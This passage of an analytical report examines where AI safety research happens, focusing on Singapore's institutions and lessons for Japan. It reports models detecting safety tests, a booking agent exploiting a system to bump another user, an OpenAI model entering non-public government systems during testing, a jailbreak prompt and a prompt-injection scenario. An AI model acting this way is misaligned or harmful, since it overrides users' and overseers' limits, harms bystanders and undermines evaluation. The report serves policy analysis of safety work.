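The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) provides shared desks, events and a community for people who work on AI safety. Its launch party drew 112 people. The members who gave talks there included staff of Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society, all of which began outside Singapore. SASH therefore seems to have started largely by gathering people who already worked for foreign organisations. Möhn had no such employer and so could not have joined a hub that way.

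SASH scheduled its first fellowship for 21 September to 4 December 2026. According to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open*, each fellow would receive S$5,000 (about US$3,900) a month, free housing and travel, and weekly advice from a mentor. Each project could use up to US$30,000 of computing power. The research areas included loss of control.

The mentors came from Oxford, the National University of Singapore, Tsinghua, Fudan, Concordia AI and FAR.AI, among other places. Most of these are outside Singapore, so some of the mentoring was presumably by video call. Japan's groups could run a similar fellowship in Tokyo, using remote mentors to make up for the shortage of senior researchers there, if they had the money for stipends. But fellows still need jobs afterwards, and few employers in Singapore could offer them. SASH does not appear to have published its staff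 numbers, income or number of fellows.

### A state institute and accredited testers

Singapore's government gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing university centre. According to its *About Us* page, the Singapore AI Safety Institute is a partnership between the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for digital technology and media. The centre has a S$50 million grant (about US$39 million) that started in October 2022, but not all of it is for AI safety, because the centre also works on technology for sharing data safely.

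The institute gives no staff figure, but the centre aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust. Even if all 100 went into AI safety, they would be fewer than the roughly 120 technical staff at London-based organisations in the 2025 count.

Much of the institute's testing concerns languages and AI agents. It has worked with Japan's institute on translating safety benchmarks, and with South Korea's on testing whether agents leak private data while doing routine office tasks. In a 2026 challenge, people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications reveal data in English and regional languages. The Singapore institute reported that the applications protected data inconsistently and that their safeguards in several languages were inadequate. Most of this work, like most of J-AISI's, is safety research in the broad sense.

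Singapore has gone further than Japan in creating a market for testing. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in a speech that Ajay quotes that companies told to test their AI want to know which testers they can trust. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now accredits testing firms. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five, announced on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation examines each firm's technical skill, operations and finances, then accredits it for one year and only for particular kinds of test.

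On the same day IMDA released a guide to testing AI agents. Testers identify the risks, design tests, study the results and the logs of what the agent did, and keep monitoring the agent once it is in use. IMDA's chief executive mentioned an agent in Australia that, while booking a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place, without reading the logs, could have passed that agent.

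*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes the guide as one of several recent tools meant to give Singapore a worldwide reputation as a testbed for AI safety. Accreditation could create jobs in private firms without adding to the civil service, but only if enough companies pay for tests. None of the coverage gives a number of jobs.

### Foreign offices

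FAR.AI, whose researchers broke through DeepSeek's safeguards, announced its Singapore office on 30 July 2026 in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). The office is its first outside the United States. FAR.AI and IMDA are studying how persuasive chatbots are and how this could affect vulnerable users. FAR.AI had already written a paper with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on the security of AI agents and worked with a professor at the National University of Singapore. The announcement gives no headcount and lists no vacancies.

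The big developers have brought many more jobs, but apparently few in safety. OpenAI plans to have about 200 roles in Singapore within a few years and to commit more than S$300 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Open First Applied AI Lab Outside US in Singapore* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* describes the new lab as a unit for deployment and partnerships, with no frontier research.

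Anthropic opened an office in Singapore in October and had 12 local vacancies that day, in fields such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The company also agreed to exchange technical knowledge with the government about evaluating its models, but Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Japan had both an Anthropic office and a similar agreement first, so neither can explain why independent safety groups have done better in Singapore than in Japan.

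### Testing Chinese models from Singapore

Neo Research, an evaluation lab that grew out of SASH, published an audit in June 2026 comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with several other models. The lab's founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, wanted to know whether the models recognised that they were being tested. They used a test first developed by Anthropic, which puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American ones, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

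DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 per cent for awareness of being tested, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39 per cent, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 60 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80 per cent. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* says these figures show that the models both recognised the test and changed their behaviour. But Chow defines the measure as recognition alone, and a model may note that a scenario looks fictional without acting any differently.

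DeepSeek's low score is not very reassuring either, since the researchers attribute it to weaker reasoning. A three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training also worked on V4 Pro, but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max.

Two people in Tokyo could have run these tests, because DeepSeek's weights are public. Being in Singapore may have helped more with how people received the results than with the testing itself. Ajay reports that Chinese media covered the audit. Chinese readers could dismiss NIST's criticism of DeepSeek as American salesmanship more easily than they could an audit from Singapore.

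### The Singapore Consensus

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration of the AI summit in Paris. Two months later Singapore hosted a meeting of scientists to agree on what safety research the world most needed. The meeting led to the Singapore Consensus, published on 8 May (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article by IMDA officials. The experts sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

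A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14. Five members work at Chinese organisations, among them Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Four work at American ones, three in Singapore and two, including Yoshua Bengio, in Montreal. The other contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and Europeans from Oxford, the French institute Inria and the EU's AI Office. They took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers or governments.

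Japan had one contributor, Yuma Kurihara of J-AISI. Four of the five testing firms that Singapore accredited in October also had at least one contributor. Contributing is an inexpensive way for a small firm to meet the people who run safety teams at the large developers.

The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems for AI failures and misuse. The contributors added it because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also gave more weight to open-weight models and to models that can undermine tests or human control. They consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release, which supports Tencent's approach with Hy4. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege, which means giving an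 agent only the access it needs for its task.

Evidence that the Consensus has changed anything in practice is harder to find. It covers so much that researchers can agree to it without giving up their own priorities, and it leaves open who should pay for the work. Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, a problem more research would not solve.

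### What drew the work there

Ajay credits Singapore's specialty in testing and verification, and notes that FAR.AI opened its office in the same month as the new Consensus, "causal or not". The timing is poor evidence, since an organisation could hardly plan a foreign office in four weeks. FAR.AI's earlier projects with two state agencies are better evidence, because they show that the government gave a safety organisation work in its own field. Japan could do the same quite easily, since J-AISI already plans a trial of conformity assessment and could invite a foreign non-profit to help test models in Japanese.

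State funding only partly explains Singapore's role in AI safety work. The S$50 million grant is smaller than J-AISI's latest supplementary budget alone. Singapore is also putting more than S$1 billion into public AI research between 2025 and 2030, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Allocates SGD 1 Billion to Strengthen AI Research Ecosystem* (2026), but this covers all AI research, not just safety.

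How the money is spent may matter more than the amount. Singapore's grant supports a university centre whose tasks include training researchers and helping other institutions do research, while J-AISI buys much of its work through tenders that small groups have little chance of winning. Japan could give a university a similar grant without spending more than it does now.

Singapore's government works in English, so a researcher from London can read its guidelines and talk to the officials who wrote them. In Tokyo the same person would need good Japanese or a colleague to interpret. The argument that English draws safety researchers to Singapore rests mostly on common sense, as nobody seems to have asked them how much it influenced their choice. English alone cannot be enough, because many other English-speaking cities have no hub. A laboratory in Japan can also work in English, as AI Safety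 Tokyo already does, even though the government works in Japanese.

Some evidence suggests that Singapore's visa rules make it easier to hold meetings there. Chinese citizens have been able to visit for up to 30 days without a visa since February 2024, but they need one for Japan. In a 2025 funding appeal, AI Governance Exchange, a group that tries to connect Chinese and Western safety researchers, wrote that many researchers could not travel directly between China and the United States. It wanted to bring them together around a machine-learning conference in Singapore that April. But it isn't clear that a researcher would find it easier to take a job in Singapore than in Japan. Singapore sets a minimum salary for most professional work passes, which a small non-profit may struggle to pay.

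The best-supported reason for basing safety work in Singapore is its neutrality. The founders of AI Governance Exchange chose Singapore because China controls non-profits tightly and they would have lost their neutrality by registering in the United States. Concordia AI has held events there with IMDA's support, including one in January 2026 that presented Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*. The Singapore government's *NAIS update* (2026), a revision of its national AI strategy, lists becoming a stronger "trusted hub for open exchange" among its aims.

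However, a meeting place does not need many permanent staff. The two founders of AI Governance Exchange, for whom Singapore's neutrality was a reason to be there, had no salary and were living on their savings, much like the volunteers in Tokyo. The organisation was asking for about US$5,000 to register as a non-profit.

Japan would find neutrality the hardest of these advantages to copy, because Chinese institutions are unlikely to see a military ally of the United States as neutral. Japanese researchers can still benefit from Singapore's neutrality by going there. The flight from Tokyo takes about seven hours, and SASH's fellowship pays for it.

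## Whether the uneven spread of safety research increases the danger

There are four main reasons to think it matters that most AI safety jobs are in two countries. Models built in one country are used in others, researchers can't learn every skill from papers, Americans hear little about Chinese safety work, and warnings from a few Western cities may persuade few people elsewhere. The concentration may not matter much, though, if a researcher in Tokyo can read what people in Berkeley publish and fly to Singapore to meet them.

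### Models that cross borders

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi downloads an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and uses it as an agent to sort email. An attacker sends the hospital a message with hidden instructions to forward patients' records. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. If the hospital's agent follows them, Kenyan patients are harmed because a Chinese model had weak safeguards, and DeepSeek cannot correct the hospital's copy.

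DeepSeek's agents are 12 times as likely as American agents to follow malicious instructions, but this ratio does not show how often either kind follows them. If American agents follow 0.5 per cent of malicious instructions, DeepSeek's follow 6 per cent. If American agents follow 5 per cent, DeepSeek's follow 60 per cent, which is too high for hospital use.

One careful developer cannot solve the problem either, because an attacker can try one model after another until a capable one complies. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

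Chinese regulators would reply that the deployed service matters more than the model, because few people can run the largest models and the state can inspect the businesses that do. They are also confident that they could withdraw a dangerous model after its release. According to Cognitive Revolution, they could remove it from official lists and press cloud companies to stop hosting it, and Labenz thinks they could find an unregistered operator from its electricity use.

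Chinese developers also say that open weights help defenders because security teams can inspect and modify the models, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported. Officials in Beijing may worry more about closed American models, which they cannot inspect. They regard models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as security risks, according to *ChinaTechNews*'s *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

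This reply works fairly well for China but poorly for Kenya. Labenz argues that no other government could recall a model in this way, so a release that China could reverse at home is permanent abroad. He worries most about biological weapons, which could eventually harm China too. A model's size also protects people less than the reply implies. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight large AI chips. A criminal group could rent such a server, though few people have one at home.

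More safety researchers in China may not fix this. Users can remove refusal training from an open-weight model, so the developer's decisions about training data and release matter more. A company can ignore safety researchers' good advice on both. xAI reportedly has hardly any safety researchers, although it could recruit from the largest pool of them in the world.

A large safety team does not guarantee that a model stays within bounds. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. The model's weights were closed and OpenAI had one of the largest safety staffs in the industry, but the model still got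 into a government system in another country.

### What people learn on the job

Researchers can learn from a paper which scenarios to use when testing a model for deception and how to score the results. They may not learn which odd results come from a badly written prompt, or how long to keep attacking a model before concluding that its safeguards work. They also have to persuade colleagues to delay a launch when the results are bad. People usually learn these skills by working with experienced testers, so a country where many people read safety papers but few have experience testing models may test its own models badly.

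The uneven spread of safety research plausibly increases the danger, though this claim is based more on common sense than on measurement. The obvious objection is that most safety research is public and Chinese companies follow it closely, one of them through daily reports from an AI agent.

Copying may even be a deliberate strategy. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, said that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. He thinks they expect American labs to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and believe they can use the results.

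Whether a developer can rely on safety research done abroad depends on when that research is published. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind the American frontier. If an American lab finds a new danger and publishes a remedy within three months, the Chinese developer has three months to adopt it before its own models become dangerous in the same way. If the remedy takes a year, the Chinese developer's models become dangerous six months before the remedy is published. If the American lab keeps the remedy secret, the Chinese developer can't copy it.

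The strategy therefore gets riskier as the gap between the two countries narrows. Some Chinese developers also want to lead. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI, a machine that outdoes human experts across many fields. A company that built AGI first would have to discover the safety problems itself.

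Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but a shortage of local safety researchers may not be the reason. Their developers have had access to the same papers as everyone else, and may have understood them but decided to spend their money on something else. Gemini and Grok are also easier to break than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even though Google and xAI have plenty of experienced people nearby. The case for local staff is strongest where the work is local, such as testing a model in Chinese or advising a Chinese ministry.

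### The "but China" argument

Labenz has the impression that about half of all arguments about AI policy in America end with the words "but China". Somebody proposes a safety rule or a pause, and somebody else objects that China will carry on regardless. Thompson explains the objection as the reasoning that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't.

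The uneven spread of safety research makes this easier to believe. An American official who has met 50 safety researchers, all from California or London, could honestly conclude that nobody in China does such work. Thompson writes that many people in the AI industry told him they were not experts on China, then defended American strategy with claims about the country.

Some of those claims are hard to reconcile with what Chinese leaders have said. In his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping discussed how people should live alongside thinking machines. He also called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to "keep AI under human control", according to Cognitive Revolution. Labenz thought the speech made Xi look like a safety hawk compared with J.D. Vance, the American vice president, who had spoken in Europe about AI.

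In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It describes frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

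A sceptic can reply that "loss of control" in a Chinese speech means the Party losing control of society. Remler similarly considers China's rules an instrument of political control, and points out that the 2025 version of the state's AI safety framework listed "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. Labenz thinks this reading is incomplete rather than wrong. The Qiushi essay supports him because it discusses a threat to human survival, which has little to do with censorship. A government that tolerates no rival power also has reason to fear a machine that nobody can switch off.

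However, Thorbecke writes in her December column that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. They may accept that the risk exists but suspect Americans of exaggerating it to hold China back. Different parts of the government may also disagree with each other.

None of this shows that China would slow down. Its leaders could pay for more safety research and still race to build the most capable models. The best precedent for restraint is from 2023, when the government held back ChatGPT-style services, but Chinese companies had less to lose then.

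The other weak point in the argument is the claim that America can't slow down alone. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries do face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer if both slowed down, but each has a reason to race whatever the other does. But he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a permanent "decisive strategic advantage", and specialists in nuclear security have told him they find the idea hard to accept. If they are right, America could delay briefly without falling permanently behind, even if China did not slow down.

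More Chinese safety research might therefore do little to change American policy. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump's reason would still apply if China had thousands of safety researchers, and Bessent's would weaken somewhat, but only if their work made Chinese models harder to misuse.

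### Warnings from a few cities

A field that recruits mostly in California and London may also share the blind spots of people there. Jordan Schneider, who edits the publication ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. Sheehan said that Americans tend to treat each new AI incident as evidence about how close AGI is, while China's leaders look at such evidence without that conclusion in mind.

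Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has written that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. If the Chinese expectation is right, a safety field based in San Francisco could spend too much on the sudden scenario and too little on robots.

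Remler, who is much more hostile to China than any of these people, also accuses Western researchers of a narrow outlook. He argues that their fixation on American frontier models has given Chinese developers "a free pass". By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models came out. He wants an assessment published within 72 hours of each release.

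The narrow spread of safety research also affects who listens to its warnings. Lily Kuo's September 2026 New York Times report, republished in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with a simpler answer that people in Beijing might give, which is to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. To many in China, warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and Western. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

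Chinese researchers are studying the technical side of whether anyone could shut down an AI system. Thorbecke reports that a safety lab in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of loss of control were already appearing. A Chinese official would find this result harder to dismiss as an American attempt to slow China down than a similar result from Berkeley.

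China's change of mind on climate change suggests how much local research can matter. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, recalls that some Chinese commentators used to call climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back the country's development. Twelve government agencies then spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. In 2006 they reported that worsening droughts and other effects were already threatening the country's food supply. Chan regards this as a major turning point, and by 2011 clean technology was a core part of the national five-year plan.

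Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. He thinks that until recently they paid more attention to political and social risks such as deepfakes. The comparison with climate is encouraging, but if China began a study of AI now and it took as long as the climate study, it would not finish until late 2030.

There are two good objections to the argument that the uneven spread of safety research increases the danger. First, setting up groups in more cities does not guarantee a wider range of ideas, because much of the Chinese research so far has close Western counterparts. Second, it may not take many people to win a government's trust. The small circle of experts behind CnAISDA won the state's support when the Chinese field was still tiny. A few respected people, if they have research to cite, may achieve more than several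 hundred unknown ones.

### The talks between the United States and China

Trade and finance officials, rather than safety experts, seem to have led the talks on AI between Washington and Beijing in late 2026. The two sides discussed AI during economic and trade consultations before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). If safety experts in both countries could build trust where politicians could not, these talks were an obvious place for them to help.

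During the visit the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's statement still used "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

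Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. For instance, if a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American power company during a test, Washington would need to know quickly whether anyone had told it to. A call from Beijing would help only if people on both ends understood how such an agent could go wrong.

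Bessent came closest to proposing that the countries share research expertise when he said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke writes that China's official account had one line on AI, which called for better communication, prevention of security risks and human control. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

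Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke called this "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the Department of Commerce had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

The announced results do not include shared testing methods, joint experiments or visits by researchers. Experts may have advised either side privately, but shared research expertise does not appear to have played a part in the governments' agreements. The September agreements may still prove useful. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

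Chinese universities have plenty of people who could discuss model testing with Americans, and some already do at meetings in Singapore, so a shortage of Chinese experts probably doesn't explain the thin results. The Chinese and American governments would have to let their experts share more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who made the climate comparison, has suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hinder this. Thorbecke wants companies and researchers to have their own direct channels, which would not require a treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

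### How far this applies to Japan

Japan uses frontier models much more than it builds them, so it adds little to the danger that open-weight models pose to other countries, but models released elsewhere can still cause harm in Japan. A hospital in Osaka that installed a badly protected agent would be in the same position as the one in Nairobi, and would need someone to test the agent in Japanese before it had access to any patients' records.

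The argument about skills therefore applies to Japan better than the other arguments do. A paper from Berkeley can explain how to test whether a model will help a fraudster, but it won't show whether the model will write a convincing script for a Japanese "ore-ore" scam call. Foreign developers could pay for such tests, and some probably do, but Japan's government would find it hard to decide whether to believe the results without experienced testers of its own.

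The "but China" argument does not apply to Japan, because nobody in Washington opposes a safety rule for fear that Japan might race ahead. More safety research in Tokyo would therefore not remove an American excuse for opposing such rules. Japanese researchers might contribute different ideas, such as their interest in coexistence with AI, but they have had little presence in international discussions so far, as their near-absence from the Singapore Consensus suggests.

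Japan could also help its allies understand models built elsewhere. Remler recommends that the State Department meet monthly with a core group of allies to share information on Chinese AI. Japan would be an obvious member, but it would have little to share unless it had people testing Chinese models. Japan's shortage of safety researchers probably increases the danger to people in Japan much more than to everyone else.

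### An illustration: where one more researcher helps most

The numbers here are invented. A large hub has 1,000 safety researchers and a small one has 50. Suppose, as in the logarithmic model, that the value of one more researcher falls in proportion to the number already there, and that it also depends on how much influence researchers in that place have on frontier developers:

value of one more researcher = influence ÷ number already there

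If the two hubs have equal influence, one more person is worth 20 times as much in the small hub (1/50) as in the large one (1/1,000). If the small hub has less influence, its advantage shrinks.

| Small hub's influence, compared with the large hub's | Value of one more researcher there, compared with the large hub |
|---|---|
| Equal | 20 times |
| One-half | 10 times |
| One-tenth | 2 times |
| One-twentieth | The same |
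| One-fiftieth | 0.4 times |

The small hub is the better choice unless its influence is less than one-twentieth as great. Some kinds of work easily exceed that fraction. If a tester in a small hub finds a serious fault in a popular model and tells the developer, the developer has much the same reason to fix it wherever the tester works. But an outsider who wants to change how a company trains its next model could easily have less than a twentieth of an employee's influence, because outsiders know little about that training.

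The formula treats each hub as a separate pool of work, which is wrong for research that anyone can read. If all 1,050 people publish on the same problem, the next researcher adds about 1/1,050 wherever she lives. Suppose half of a researcher's value comes from such published work, which is equally influential from either hub, and half from local work such as training students. If local work is also equally influential in both hubs, the small hub's advantage falls from 20 times to about 11 times. If the small hub's local work has one-tenth of the influence, its advantage falls from twice to about one and a half times.

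The formula also fails for very small groups, as Möhn's years in Kagoshima suggest, so it can't be used to choose between a hub of 1,000 researchers and a town with one. Even 50 researchers may be too few if each studies something different.

Pay also matters. By Koskinen's estimates, a donor could employ about two researchers in Japan for the price of one in the United States, which would lower the influence that the small hub needs from one-twentieth to about one-fortieth. That comparison is relevant to a donor who can create jobs, but a researcher with a job offer in London and only unpaid work in Tokyo has to consider how long her savings will last.

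Finally, the formula includes influence on developers but not on governments. A researcher in Beijing who helps draft a national testing standard could affect every company that has to follow it, even if none of them has read her papers. A researcher in Tokyo might have similar influence by persuading the AI Safety Institute to add loss of control to its planned tests.
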